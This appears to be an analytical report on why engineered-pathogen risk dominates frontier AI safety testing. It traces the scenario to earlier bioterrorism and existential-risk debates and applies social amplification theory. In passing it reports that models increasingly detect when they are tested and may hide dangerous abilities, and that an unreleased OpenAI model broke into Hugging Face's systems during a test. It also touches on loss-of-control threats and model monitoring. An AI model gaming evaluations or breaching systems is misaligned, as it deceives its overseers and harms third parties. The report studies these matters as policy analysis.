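# Why engineered pathogens became the leading catastrophe in AI safety evaluation, and whether they crowd out other risks

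## AI risk testing and the scenario at its centre

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them for dangers before release, and some government institutes and independent organisations test them too. They check whether a model helps with cyberattacks, whether it might escape human control, and how it treats a user in distress, among other things. Since 2023, testers have given special attention to the engineered-pathogen scenario, in which a person or group uses AI to make or obtain a pathogen able to cause mass death, and then releases it.

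In September 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?*, which asks why biological risk gets special attention when large language models (LLMs) are generalists and could raise many security threats. Every published safety framework that Anthropic reviewed mentioned biological risk. The company thought this priority was right, mainly because an epidemic can spread far beyond its first victims and because biotechnology has become easier to obtain. Other explanations are possible, and weighing them requires some knowledge of how test results lead to decisions.

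### From a threat to a decision

A frontier safety policy is a developer's published set of rules for testing its most capable models for severe risks and responding when a model reaches a limit. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, counts twelve published policies. Most of them follow the same sequence of threat model, test, capability threshold and safeguard.

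A threat model describes how harm could happen, including who acts, how AI helps them, what steps they take and what results. When Anthropic tightened its safeguards in 2025, its threat model concerned people with a basic scientific education who wanted a weapon and had a chatbot to advise them.

The threat model determines what testers measure. The cheapest tests ask a model questions and compare its answers with those of specialists. An uplift trial costs more but comes closer to the threat. It compares people who have the model with people who do not on the same task, and the difference in their performance is the uplift. In Anthropic's trials, participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a hypothetical biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and the other also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Biodefence experts graded the plans, and participants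 with the newest model, Claude Opus 4, scored much higher and made substantially fewer critical errors. The size of the uplift depends on the baseline, so OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, measures help to novices against the tools available in 2021, according to the policy extracts that METR collects. If the baseline moved with each new model, a dangerous model could look harmless because its predecessor was already dangerous.

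The developer then compares the result with a capability threshold, a level of ability that requires stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets one at the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain, and deploy, chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. No trial score translates directly into "significantly", so someone has to judge whether a model's help qualifies. Anthropic added protections to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold in its policy at the time. These included automated filters that check requests and answers in real time and block a narrow class of harmful material, and security against theft of the model.

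A model can cross a risk threshold and still be released. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of cyber capability in a forthcoming model, Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says a model reaches that level if, for instance, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed that the model met the threshold and described delays to its development while staff strengthened the safeguards. OpenAI, which itself judged the safeguards good enough, released Astra two days later, at first limiting its most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers.

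Policies also vary in how firmly they bind the companies that write them. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that in the first version of its policy, Anthropic committed to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next capability level. The 2026 rewrite separates what Anthropic expects to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the company does not promise to follow the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

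Passing a safety test does not prove that a model is safe. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review guided by more than 100 experts, describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that a model's performance before release does not reliably predict its usefulness or risk afterwards. Models have also become better at recognising when they are being tested, so a dangerous ability may stay hidden until after public release.

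### Who tests, and where the results appear

Developers run the evaluations their own policies require. Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have also tested Anthropic's models before release under voluntary arrangements. Outside organisations contribute in narrower ways. SecureBio designed a virology troubleshooting test that Anthropic uses, and METR has examined Anthropic's written case that its models are safe.

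Most results reach the public in a system card, a report that the developer publishes with a model to describe its tests and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers the cyber threshold as well as conversations about self-harm, protections for users under 18, and attempts to trick the model into giving forbidden help. Since February 2026, Anthropic's policy has also required Risk Reports, which explain the company's overall reasoning about danger, with some redactions. METR published a review of the first report's section on automated research. California law now adds to these voluntary practices by requiring large developers to publish a framework that explains their thresholds.

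Outsiders see only what a developer chooses or is required to publish. They can't count tests that a company never describes, and a long chapter in a system card may reflect the company's wish to explain a result as much as the effort put into testing.

### The scenario and its rivals

In the two main versions of the engineered-pathogen scenario, AI helps a novice produce a known threat or helps experts create a new one. Anthropic and OpenAI set separate thresholds for the two, and Anthropic intends the second to cover events with consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse. Policies seldom give the scenario its own category. Many place it under chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, while OpenAI groups biology with chemistry. A test in these categories may concern a poison, or a disease that does not spread between people, so a count of "CBRN tests" overstates the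 attention given to pandemics.

Testers also have to make time for several other dangers. Cyberattack ranks closest to engineered pathogens and has a longer record of actual harm. Bengio and colleagues report that criminals and groups linked to states already use AI in their operations. Loss of control means that AI systems act against the intentions of the people responsible for them, who cannot stop or correct them. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is, and some think it could plausibly lead to human extinction. The subject became less abstract in the summer of 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could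 do.

Automated AI research worries developers because, if models could do the work of a whole research staff, every other dangerous ability might arrive before the safeguards against it. Anthropic would consider its threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress roughly doubled and automation was probably part of the reason.

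Companies are less consistent about mass manipulation, the use of AI to change beliefs or behaviour on a large scale. Google DeepMind includes it in its policy. OpenAI leaves it out of the three categories that its main policy tracks, but gives it a heading in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it published to explain how its practices fit new legal requirements in California and the EU (OpenAI, 2026). Concentration of power is the danger that a company, a government or a small group uses AI to gain control that nobody else can check. OpenAI's leaders raise it in *People must remain in control of the future*, where they present competition as one protection against it. METR's table of the threats that the twelve policies cover does not list it as a category for any of them.

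Everyday harms, such as fraud, sexual images made without consent, bad advice to vulnerable people and emotional dependence on chatbots, are happening now, and some experts would begin with them. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a report for the World Internet Conference, identify crime and other misuse, the integrity of information, and critical systems as the most pressing current concerns. They put catastrophic risks in a separate class that needs assessment in advance, because the conditions that might trigger them remain poorly understood. They rank risks by harm already visible, whereas frontier safety policies select for severity, so the two lists would differ even if everyone agreed on the facts.

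### Four meanings of "dominate"

The claim that the engineered-pathogen scenario dominates AI safety testing can mean at least four things, and each needs its own evidence.

It can mean that the scenario is named everywhere. Anthropic's observation supports this reading, but a company can mention a risk in one sentence without tracking it. METR's table, for example, lists no biological category for the Canadian developer Cohere.

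A risk that every policy names could still receive only one simple test, so depth of testing is a more demanding standard. It depends on how many tests a developer runs on each risk, how closely those tests resemble the threat, and whether they involve human participants or only a bank of questions.

A risk may also dominate by being the first to trigger safeguards. Which risk came first depends on the level of safeguard. Anthropic adopted stronger protections in 2025 because of the risk from biological and chemical weapons, and OpenAI's models neared its "High" threshold for biology in June of that year. OpenAI did not release a model that it treated as "High" in cybersecurity until February 2026. Astra, the first OpenAI model to reach the higher "Critical" level in any category, reached it because of its cyber abilities.

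Lastly, the scenario might receive the most staff, money, computing power and senior managers' time. This sense is the hardest to check because system cards don't itemise these resources. The limited evidence available includes a large, recurring use of computing power for a danger other than pathogens. OpenAI's new monitoring for concerning behaviour by its own models adds roughly 20% to the computing needed for the work it covers, according to Constantin, and the company requires it in reinforcement learning for its most capable models.

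### Low share, absence and crowding out

Even if the scenario dominates in all four ways, it may not have taken any effort away from other risks. An evaluation portfolio is the set of risk tests that a developer or institute runs and how it divides effort among them. A risk has a low share if it takes up little of the portfolio. It is absent if nobody tests for it, perhaps because no one knows how or because another team handles it under other rules. Anthropic, for instance, leaves many non-catastrophic harms to its usage policy and its research on social effects.

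Crowding out is a stronger claim. It means that other risks receive less attention or money than they would have without the focus on one risk. Examining the portfolio alone cannot establish this, because it does not reveal what those other risks would have received otherwise.

A developer's accounts alone are not enough to determine whether a focus on biology takes money from other risks, because the answer depends on what the developer would have spent otherwise. A hypothetical developer might spend $10 million on risk tests in one year: $4 million on biology, $3 million on loss of control and $3 million on everything else. The next year it spends $30 million, with $18 million for biology, $6 million for loss of control and $6 million for the rest. The budget for loss of control has doubled, but its share has fallen from 30% to 20%. If the board tripled the total only because biology alarmed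 it, and would otherwise have repeated the first year's budget, the focus on biology brought loss-of-control testing an extra $3 million. If the board had already settled on $30 million, and would have spent $10 million of it on loss of control without the alarm over biology, the focus took $4 million from that work.

A company might have enough money for a new team but too few qualified evaluators, or too little time before a release date, to run every test properly. Crowding out is most likely when two risks need the same resource and its supply is fixed. Virologists and network security specialists are poor substitutes for each other, so hiring more virologists may take little from cyber testing, although both areas need attention from the same managers.

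### Five possible explanations

Engineered pathogens may deserve their priority because the danger is severe and likely enough. If so, attention should rise when good trials find uplift and ease when they do not, and other risks with similar expected harm should receive similar treatment.

Alternatively, AI developers may have inherited the focus on engineered pathogens. Officials and scientists argued about bioterrorism long before chatbots existed, and AI developers may have adopted their threat models when they brought in their experts. One sign of this would be assumptions about attackers that predate AI and that nobody has re-examined since.

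A third possible explanation is the social amplification of risk, in which people and institutions make a risk signal stronger or weaker as they pass it on. If this explains why engineered pathogens became the priority, concern should have jumped in response to publicity rather than discoveries, and claims should have lost their caveats as they passed from laboratories to newspapers or legislatures.

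Engineered pathogens may have become the central scenario partly because evaluators can test only for what they know how to measure. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that OpenAI counts a danger as relevant to its framework only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and immediate or irreversible. OpenAI puts areas without adequate evaluation methods in a secondary group for research. Anthropic likewise limits its tests of automated research to AI research for now, in part because that field is "more tractable to assess" than others. Measurability therefore influences what companies test, but it is less clear whether it explains the prominence of biology, since a virology quiz is easy to run but a realistic laboratory trial is not.

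Finally, organisations may have copied one another. Anthropic (2026) says in its policy's history that it wanted to offer an example others could draw on. In *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises companies to cover CBRN weapons and cyberattacks, and finds no broad consensus on which other risks belong in a policy. Shared wording would suggest copying, and so would a company setting a biological threshold that its models could not plausibly come near.

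All five can be partly true. A scenario that entered AI safety from an older debate may have stayed because it was easy to test, and a late adopter may have copied a sound priority. Evidence of copying or publicity therefore does not show that the danger is small, but it does make agreement between companies less informative. Twelve policies that borrow from one original are only slightly stronger evidence than the original alone, and much weaker evidence than twelve companies reaching the same conclusion separately.

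## The bioterrorism debate that AI safety inherited

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, American officials had been arguing about biological terrorism for more than 25 years. A smaller group of researchers and donors had ranked engineered pandemics alongside AI among the threats to humanity's survival for over a decade. The two groups began separately, but by 2022 they shared institutions, money and some people.

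### How Washington came to expect an attack

*Terrorists and biological weapons* (Wright, 2006), a history that draws on government documents and interviews with nine participants, reports that few people in Washington connected terrorists with biological weapons at the end of the Cold War. Opinion began to shift after 20 March 1995, when Aum Shinrikyo, a wealthy Japanese cult that had recruited scientists, released a nerve agent in the Tokyo subway and killed 13 people. Aum had also tried and failed to make biological weapons. Richard Clarke, who coordinated counterterrorism in the Clinton White House, acknowledged that failure but concluded that "terrorists in general have already begun using weapons of mass destruction". The phrase covers chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, so a chemical attack that killed 13 people could serve as a precedent for an epidemic. Today's AI safety policies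 group the same weapons under the heading CBRN.

The Soviet weapons programme was better evidence that biological weapons could kill on a large scale. Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of the supposedly civilian network that hid much of the programme, defected in 1992. In February 1998 he told American television viewers that Soviet weapons could have killed everyone on Earth several times over. Other guests on the same broadcast said terrorists could easily produce such weapons. Wright contrasts this claim with the enormous size of the Soviet facilities. Alibek's account did give officials one reasonable worry, that former Soviet specialists might sell their skills.

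President Bill Clinton's interest in bioterrorism came partly from a novel, Richard Preston's *The Cobra Event* (1997), in which a scientist releases an engineered virus in New York. Craig Venter, a genome scientist, recommended it when Clinton asked him whether terrorists could redesign viruses. Clinton (1999), in *Interview With Judith Miller and William J. Broad*, said he had found Preston's sources "fairly credible". Some of them were already arguing in Washington that bioterrorism was a serious threat. Richard Danzig, a defence official, had helped Preston gain access to people in government, and William Patrick, a veteran of the old American weapons programme, had advised him.

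Clinton and members of his Cabinet then consulted seven specialists at the White House on 10 April 1998. The group included Venter and Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel-winning geneticist who had campaigned for biodefence for years, and both men had helped to choose its members. The specialists told Clinton that his fears were plausible and asked for almost $2 billion over five years. Wright reports that all but one of the seven later belonged to or advised biotechnology companies with biodefence contracts. In *Remarks at the National Academy of Sciences* (1999), Clinton joked that thanks to Lederberg's panel nobody now thought he was "just reading too many novels late at night".

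Officials also learned about the threat through exercises. A few weeks before the White House meeting, Clarke had put about 40 senior officials through one in which an invented hybrid virus spread across California and the Southwest. They discovered they had little idea how to respond, but nobody examined whether terrorists could make such a virus. In June 2001 the Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense Strategies and three partner organisations ran a more famous exercise, Dark Winter, in which former senator Sam Nunn played a president facing a smallpox attack on three states. After two simulated weeks, the players faced 16,000 cases and had too little vaccine. The designers had assumed each infected person would infect ten more, a rate some epidemiologists thought too high.

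Both exercises could reveal weaknesses in the response, but they couldn't show how likely an attack was, because the organisers had assumed one. Many officials made the same assumption. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Bad Medicine for Biological Terror* (2000) recounts that William Cohen, the defence secretary, insisted that the question was when an attack would come, not whether.

The press mostly ignored dissenters inside and outside the government. Brian Jenkins, a terrorism specialist, studied what terrorists had done and found only a modest interest in germs and poisons. In 1996 he dismissed the "lunatic genius in his garage" who kills millions as a media invention. The novice in Anthropic's threat model closely resembles that figure. In 1997 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that agencies were asking for counterterrorism money without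 a sound assessment of the threat.

Paul Pillar, deputy director of the CIA's Counterterrorist Center, made an early version of the crowding-out argument. He thought the emphasis on biological attacks had "skewed priorities and misdirected resources within counterterrorism", though he did not dismiss the threat. He recalled that emergency exercises always involved a chemical or biological attack and never a conventional one. His account of the exercises carries weight because he saw the work from the inside, and the hijackers of September 2001 did use conventional means.

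### The anthrax letters, the money and a missed forecast

In the weeks after those hijackings, someone mailed letters containing anthrax to American journalists and members of Congress, and five people died. The attack seemed to confirm the warnings, but the FBI eventually concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a government biodefence researcher with access to secure laboratories. Both sides can cite the case, because it shows that one person can carry out a fatal biological attack, but the person the FBI identified was one of the country's leading specialists.

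Spending rose at once, from $1.3 billion in the 2001 fiscal year to $5 billion in 2002 and $9.5 billion in 2005, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Federal Funding for Biological Weapons Prevention and Defense* (2007). The 2005 total included a large one-off sum for buying vaccines and drugs. Sell and Watson (2013), in *Federal Agency Biodefense Funding, FY2013-FY2014*, use a narrower, civilian definition and count $78.8 billion for 2001 to 2014, with the 2014 figure taken from a budget request. Only $13.9 billion of that went to programmes solely for biodefence. The rest went to programmes that also had other purposes, such as hospital preparedness and basic research on infectious disease.

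Because of this mixture, critics can draw opposite conclusions from the same budget, and the totals alone can't show who is right. Milton Leitenberg, a biological weapons specialist at the University of Maryland, argued that bioterrorism had diverted resources from public health. Mauroni (2014) complained in *Gauging the Risk from Bioterrorism* that public health had absorbed bioterrorism work, because agencies responsible for both naturally favoured the more common diseases.

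In December 2008 a commission Congress had created issued the best-known forecast of the period. The WMD Commission's *World at Risk* (2008) warns that, unless the world acted "decisively and with great urgency", terrorists would "more likely than not" use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere by the end of 2013. The commissioners thought terrorists could get and use a biological weapon more easily than a nuclear one. They had interviewed more than 250 officials and experts but, as the Cato Institute's *Predicting Alarmism* points out, never explained how they arrived at the odds. The WMD Commission (2010) repeated the forecast just over a year later. In June 2011 its vice-chairman, former senator Jim Talent, told a House panel that bioterrorism was more feasible than ever, according to St. Louis Public Radio's *Former Sens. Talent and Graham warn bioterrorism risks*.

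Mauroni, who directed the US Air Force Counterproliferation Center, found that no terrorist attack with such a weapon had occurred anywhere in the world by the deadline, the end of 2013. There had been hoaxes with harmless powder and a few failed attempts to use ricin, a plant poison.

One miss does not refute a forecast of "more likely than not", since anyone who gives such odds honestly will often be wrong. A more serious fault is that the commission's forecast was hard to prove wrong. The commission could have credited decisive action for the absence of an attack, though Mauroni found that explanation hard to accept. The term "weapon of mass destruction" also had no clear lower limit. Islamic State was using crude chlorine bombs in Iraq and Syria soon afterwards. If the deadline had been slightly later, a generous judge could have counted those bombs and marked the forecast correct, even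 if no one had released a pathogen.

### The sceptics' case

In a 2005 report for the US Army War College, Leitenberg wrote that officials had "systematically and deliberately exaggerated" the danger, a passage that the Carnegie Endowment's *Exaggerating the Threat of Bioterrorism* (2006) quotes with approval. A review in Issues in Science and Technology of his later book contrasts his view with that of Bill Frist, the Senate majority leader, who called bioterrorism "the greatest existential threat we have in the world today". Leitenberg replied that the problem of biological weapons was wider than terrorism, and that American policy was making it worse. An expanding biodefence programme, for instance, gives more people the knowledge and materials an attacker would need. The FBI's conclusion about Ivins fits that part of his argument well. Deliberate exaggeration is harder to prove, since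 many of the people who raised the alarm seem to have believed it.

The historical record supported his side. Wright cites a study of 269 alleged uses of biological agents worldwide in the twentieth century. Many were ordinary crimes or hoaxes. In 27 substantiated cases, a terrorist group had possessed, sought, threatened to use or shown interest in a biological agent, but the group used one or tried to in only five of them. People were harmed in only one of those five cases, when the Rajneeshee cult contaminated salad bars in Oregon and made hundreds of people ill, but killed no one.

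A tally like this does little to explain the failures. Kathleen Vogel, who studies science and security, offered one explanation in her work on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people usually learn by doing and find hard to write down. She argued that published methods leave out much of what makes an experiment work. She was objecting to the usual argument that more people would be able to make weapons because biology was getting simpler and pathogens were available in nature. Her point reached people who had been making that argument, including Adalja, who admits in *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons* (2015) to having presented the argument in countless lectures, with tacit knowledge added as a qualification.

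Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to Bioweapons*, extended the argument from individuals to organisations. She studied past weapons programmes, including those of the United States and the Soviet Union, and found that even states needed more than the right information and experts. Their people also had to work in conditions that let them share their knowledge and use it together. The same obstacles appeared in South Africa's small programme and in Aum's. Secrecy makes them worse, because members of a hidden group can't freely consult outsiders, and their leaders may keep them from talking to each other. If she is right, even good instructions remove only part of the difficulty. But her evidence comes mainly from programmes that wanted reliable weapons in quantity, and a person who wanted to start one outbreak of a contagious disease might need less.

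Peter Bergen updated the record in CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal published at West Point. In 2006 and 2007 al-Qaeda in Iraq set off bombs containing chlorine, but only the explosions killed people. Islamic State at one point controlled more people than live in New York City and could tax them, yet it produced only weak mustard gas. Several militants tried to make ricin, but none in the cases Bergen describes managed to use it. In 2016 a gunman with no training from any terrorist group killed 49 people in an Orlando nightclub, about ten times as many as the anthrax letters killed.

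Olvera, in *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, reports that specialists with long laboratory experience consider pathogens poor weapons as well as difficult ones. An attacker can't choose where an infection goes or when it arrives, and can't easily protect his own side without giving the plan away. AI may help with planning and buying supplies, but it gives the same help to someone preparing a bomb or a cyberattack. This reasoning applies best to groups with political aims, because an attacker who wanted as many deaths as possible, as Aum's leaders may have, would not mind losing control of a disease.

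### Why a quiet past settles little

Defenders of the priority answer that past rarity does not limit a risk that technology is changing. Their answer is partly statistical. Suppose that each year carries the same probability *p* of an attack that causes mass death, and that 50 years pass without one. The chance of this happening is (1 − *p*)^50, which drops below 5% only when *p* is above roughly 6%. Fifty years without an attack are therefore compatible with an average of one every 17 years or so. They are just as compatible with a probability close to zero, so the calculation doesn't show that the risk is high either.

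*p* may also change. Bergen makes this argument himself, although he tells the history largely as one of hype. He points out that terrorists are often well educated, that many have studied engineering, and that AI can now design new viruses, though the ones he describes infect only bacteria. He quotes the economist Thomas Schelling's warning that planners tend "to confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable". He also finds the present alarm more believable because it comes from leaders of the AI industry and not from politicians. That is a weak reason, because scientists and company founders also raised much of the alarm in 1998, and some had a commercial interest in the response.

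The two sides disagree about what caused the past failures. A model that answers questions well could quickly raise the odds of a successful attack if would-be attackers lacked information, but it would raise them less if they lacked practical skill, working teams or any wish to use germs. Olvera allows that automated laboratories could reduce the skill an attacker needs. Laboratory trials have since begun to test part of this question, but nobody had run one with a language model when AI developers were choosing their priorities.

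### A second line, through existential risk

While Washington debated terrorism, researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute considered pandemics as part of their work on existential risks, meaning events that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had founded the institute in 2005. In July 2008, a few months before the commission published its forecast, the institute held a conference on global catastrophes, where Anders Sandberg and Bostrom asked participants how likely various disasters were by 2100. The median estimate was 30% for an engineered pandemic killing at least a million people and 10% for superintelligent AI doing so. The median estimate for human extinction was higher for AI than for an engineered pandemic.

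Toby Ord, another philosopher at the institute, gave estimates in his widely read book *The Precipice* (2020). In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, specialists in each danger answered similar questions, as did superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events over shorter periods.

| Estimate | Engineered pandemic | AI | Nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford survey, extinction by 2100 | 2% | 5% | 1% |
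| Ord, existential catastrophe within a century | about 3% | 10% | 0.1% |
| Tournament specialists, extinction by 2100 | 1% | 3% | 0.55% |
| Tournament superforecasters, extinction by 2100 | 0.01% | 0.38% | 0.074% |

Ord's figures include disasters that some people survive, so they are not strictly comparable with the others. Still, AI ranks first in every row, and engineered pandemics rank second in all but the last. The superforecasters thought nuclear war was about seven times as likely as an engineered pathogen to cause extinction, and their figure for pathogens was a hundredth of the specialists'. None of these numbers comes from a count of past events, and people who attend a conference on catastrophic risks or study them professionally are likely to take them more seriously than most people do.

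The pairing mattered because it influenced what donors funded. Dustin Moskovitz, a founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna were the main donors behind Open Philanthropy, which was renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025. Its staff looked for large problems that other donors neglected, and chose pandemics and advanced AI as their two main catastrophic risks. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave $16 million to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, successor to the centre that had run Dark Winter, and $30 million to OpenAI. Its staff also knew the older literature, and its website holds copies of the budget count by Sell and Watson and of the WMD Center's *Bio-Response Report Card* (2011), in which the leaders of the former commission graded the country's readiness for an attack.

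In May 2018, before people worried about chatbots, the Johns Hopkins centre brought the two lines together in Clade X, an exercise funded by Open Philanthropy. In the scenario, a fictional group modelled on Aum released an engineered virus that killed about 150 million people. Talent, whose commission had made the 2008 forecast, played the secretary of defence.

### Secrecy and its effect on criticism

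Biosecurity researchers have a good reason to keep some of their thinking private. A detailed account of how to start a pandemic is plainly what Bostrom called an "information hazard", meaning true information that could cause harm if it spread. But a critic would need those details to judge whether the scenario is realistic.

In 2023, David Thorstad, a philosopher who doubts that biology poses a high risk of extinction, asked senior figures in effective altruism, the movement associated with much of this philanthropy, to explain what they feared. They said the details were too dangerous to share. By his account, they also rejected his suggestion that a government health agency or the CIA could assess their claims independently. One of them conceded that Thorstad had no reason to believe an argument he was not allowed to hear.

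People working on biosecurity inside the movement had related complaints. Newcomers deferred to senior colleagues without knowing their reasons and kept returning to a short list of approved projects. Advocates asked officials for expensive measures but could not fully explain why, which made some officials suspicious. It was also hard to compare pandemics with AI, which the same community debated openly and at length.

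Governments had faced the same difficulty. When reporters asked Clinton about the sceptics' doubts in 1999, he cited intelligence on countries and groups that wanted such weapons. Earlier in the interview, he had mentioned successes he could not discuss. He may well have been right, but in both cases outsiders had to rely on the judgement of people who had already made the threat their priority. An error in a secret threat model could last a long time because few people could check it.

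### Shared people and money by 2022

Several people worked in both fields. Andrew Snyder-Beattie was research director at the Future of Humanity Institute, then took charge of biosecurity grants at Open Philanthropy. Jason Matheny had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and at the Center for Biosecurity, where the Dark Winter team moved after leaving Johns Hopkins. In 2019 he founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington research group with a strong interest in AI, with $55 million from Open Philanthropy. In 2022 he became head of the RAND Corporation, a large policy research organisation. Danzig, who had helped Preston with *The Cobra Event*, published *Technology Roulette* in 2018, a report on how militaries might lose control of new technologies, including AI and synthetic biology.

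The developers had similar ties. Dario Amodei advised Open Philanthropy on AI before he co-founded Anthropic in 2021. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board as part of the 2017 grant. In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, then a cryptocurrency billionaire, started a fund that listed AI and biological risk among its main interests. That year his companies also invested about $500 million in Anthropic, before they went bankrupt in November.

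These connections mean that the specialists an AI developer was likely to consult about catastrophe in 2022 had often read the same books and taken money from the same source. They do not mean that donors told companies which tests to run, since people who rank dangers by how many people they could kill may arrive at the same short list, and come to know one another, without any direction from donors.

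Something like a chatbot already fit their threat model. In November 2022 Kevin Esvelt, the biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology behind SecureBio, published *Delay, Detect, Defend*, a plan for protecting the world against deliberate pandemics. He predicted that within a decade tens of thousands of people who already had laboratory skills would have access to the information they needed to start a pandemic alone. He worried mainly about what scientists might publish.

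## How a warning about AI and pathogens was amplified

In November 2022, when Esvelt published his prediction, few people outside biosecurity connected AI with pandemics. Within a year, President Joe Biden had signed an order with a special rule for AI models trained on biological data, and 28 countries had singled out biotechnology as a source of risk from advanced AI. Chatbots improved greatly in that year, but hardly anyone had measured whether they helped people make a pathogen. Risk researchers have spent decades studying how warnings like this one spread well ahead of the measurements.

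### From an event to its ripples

In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) set out to explain why some hazards that experts consider minor cause great public alarm and expense. One of their examples was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. They thought the radiation released was unlikely to kill anyone, yet the accident devastated the company that ran the plant, led to stricter rules, and hardened opposition to nuclear power.

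Their account begins with an event, such as an accident, a discovery or a report that people have been exposed to something harmful. News of it then passes through what they call "stations", such as scientists who assess the risk, government agencies, journalists, campaigners and friends. People at each station ignore most of the information that reaches them, interpret the rest, judge how much it matters and compare their view with their peers' views. Then they send on a new message, which may be stronger or weaker than the one they received.

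People eventually act on what they have heard. They may protest, stop buying a product or write new regulations, and these actions have further effects, which Kasperson and colleagues compare to ripples in a pond. When Switzerland destroyed 200 tons of a contaminated cheese, French producers of the same cheese were pleased at first, but worldwide consumption of the cheese then fell by more than a quarter, regardless of who made it. A response can also change the physical danger. After Three Mile Island, operators around the world shut down and restarted their reactors more often for safety checks, although shutdown and restart are the riskiest phases of operation.

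The same process can weaken a warning, which the framework calls attenuation. Kasperson and colleagues gave the examples of radon gas in homes, smoking and driving without a seat belt, whose deadly risks were well documented but worried the public little. People need some attenuation because nobody can attend to every danger, but it can also leave a serious hazard unaddressed.

Experts can change a message before it reaches the public. In 1984 the US Environmental Protection Agency assessed a fumigant when the public was intensely concerned about chemicals in food and groundwater. Its staff concentrated on exposure through food and groundwater, although they knew that leaded petrol exposed many people to the same chemical through the air. Journalists and politicians therefore heard about tainted food and water from the start.

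Kasperson and colleagues expected a message to grow stronger when it was repeated often, debated publicly by experts, dramatised or tied to a powerful symbol. They thought adding or removing symbols might be the most effective method. They also noted that repeated stories about one risk draw attention away from others, which is a modest version of the crowding-out claim.

### Dread, novelty and cascades

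Paul Slovic, a psychologist who helped develop the framework, had already studied which hazards alarm people most. He and his colleagues asked people to rate dozens of hazards on many characteristics, and found that the ratings largely reduced to two factors, dread and the unknown. A hazard scores high on dread if people see it as uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal and unfair in whom it harms. It scores high on the unknown factor if they see it as new, invisible, slow to show its effects or poorly understood by science. Dread was the best predictor of how strictly the public wanted a hazard regulated, whereas experts' risk ratings followed expected deaths more closely.

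A pandemic started with a chatbot's help would probably score near the top on both factors, while fraud committed with the same chatbot would not. Slovic's work also helps explain why an incident that harms nobody can cause alarm. People may read a small accident in an unfamiliar system as a sign of worse to come, but learn little new from a train crash that kills many. A correct answer to a virology question is harmless in itself, but it can have this kind of "signal value".

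Jagiello and Hills (2018) tested part of the theory by giving people balanced information about a topic and having each person pass a message to the next. The messages became more negative the further they travelled, especially on a topic people dreaded. Showing participants the original information again did not correct the bias. People who already knew something about the subject distorted the message less, which matters here because most of those who relayed the warning early in the debate over AI and pathogens were specialists.

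In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, Kuran and Sunstein (1999) explained that people judge a danger partly by how easily it comes to mind, so each repetition of a claim makes it seem more plausible and leads more people to repeat it. They called this self-reinforcing process an availability cascade. Some people take others' apparent belief as evidence. Others have doubts but keep quiet because they want approval or fear looking callous. Activists can set off a cascade deliberately, and Kuran and Sunstein accepted that such campaigns sometimes do good. To limit the harm, they wanted to shield civil servants from mass demands for new rules and give the public an easily accessible database of scientific information about risks.

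Those remedies assume that the pressure comes from the public and that experts have good statistics. Sunstein (2001) wrote in *The Laws of Fear* that sensible policy will "follow statistical evidence, not ordinary people". No engineered pandemic has happened, so there are no such statistics, and the people raising the alarm in 2023 were mainly scientists and company executives. If there was a cascade, it spread among the people whom Kuran and Sunstein would have asked for the facts.

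### Amplified compared with what?

The word "amplification" suggests that there was a correct level of risk to begin with, and critics objected as soon as the 1988 article appeared. Steve Rayner, an anthropologist, worried that readers would imagine a true risk, known to experts, which society then distorts. Arie Rip, who studied science and policy, thought researchers would mostly look for exaggerated risks. Kasperson and colleagues had tried to prevent such readings by denying that risks could be divided into "true" and socially "distorted" ones. They even said amplification could correct formal estimates, which leave out real harms such as lost trust in institutions.

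Their reply is only partly convincing, because their original puzzle requires a baseline assessment of the risk. Kasperson (2012) restated the idea 24 years later in *The social amplification of risk and low-level radiation*, and he still started from events that technical experts assess as "relatively minor".

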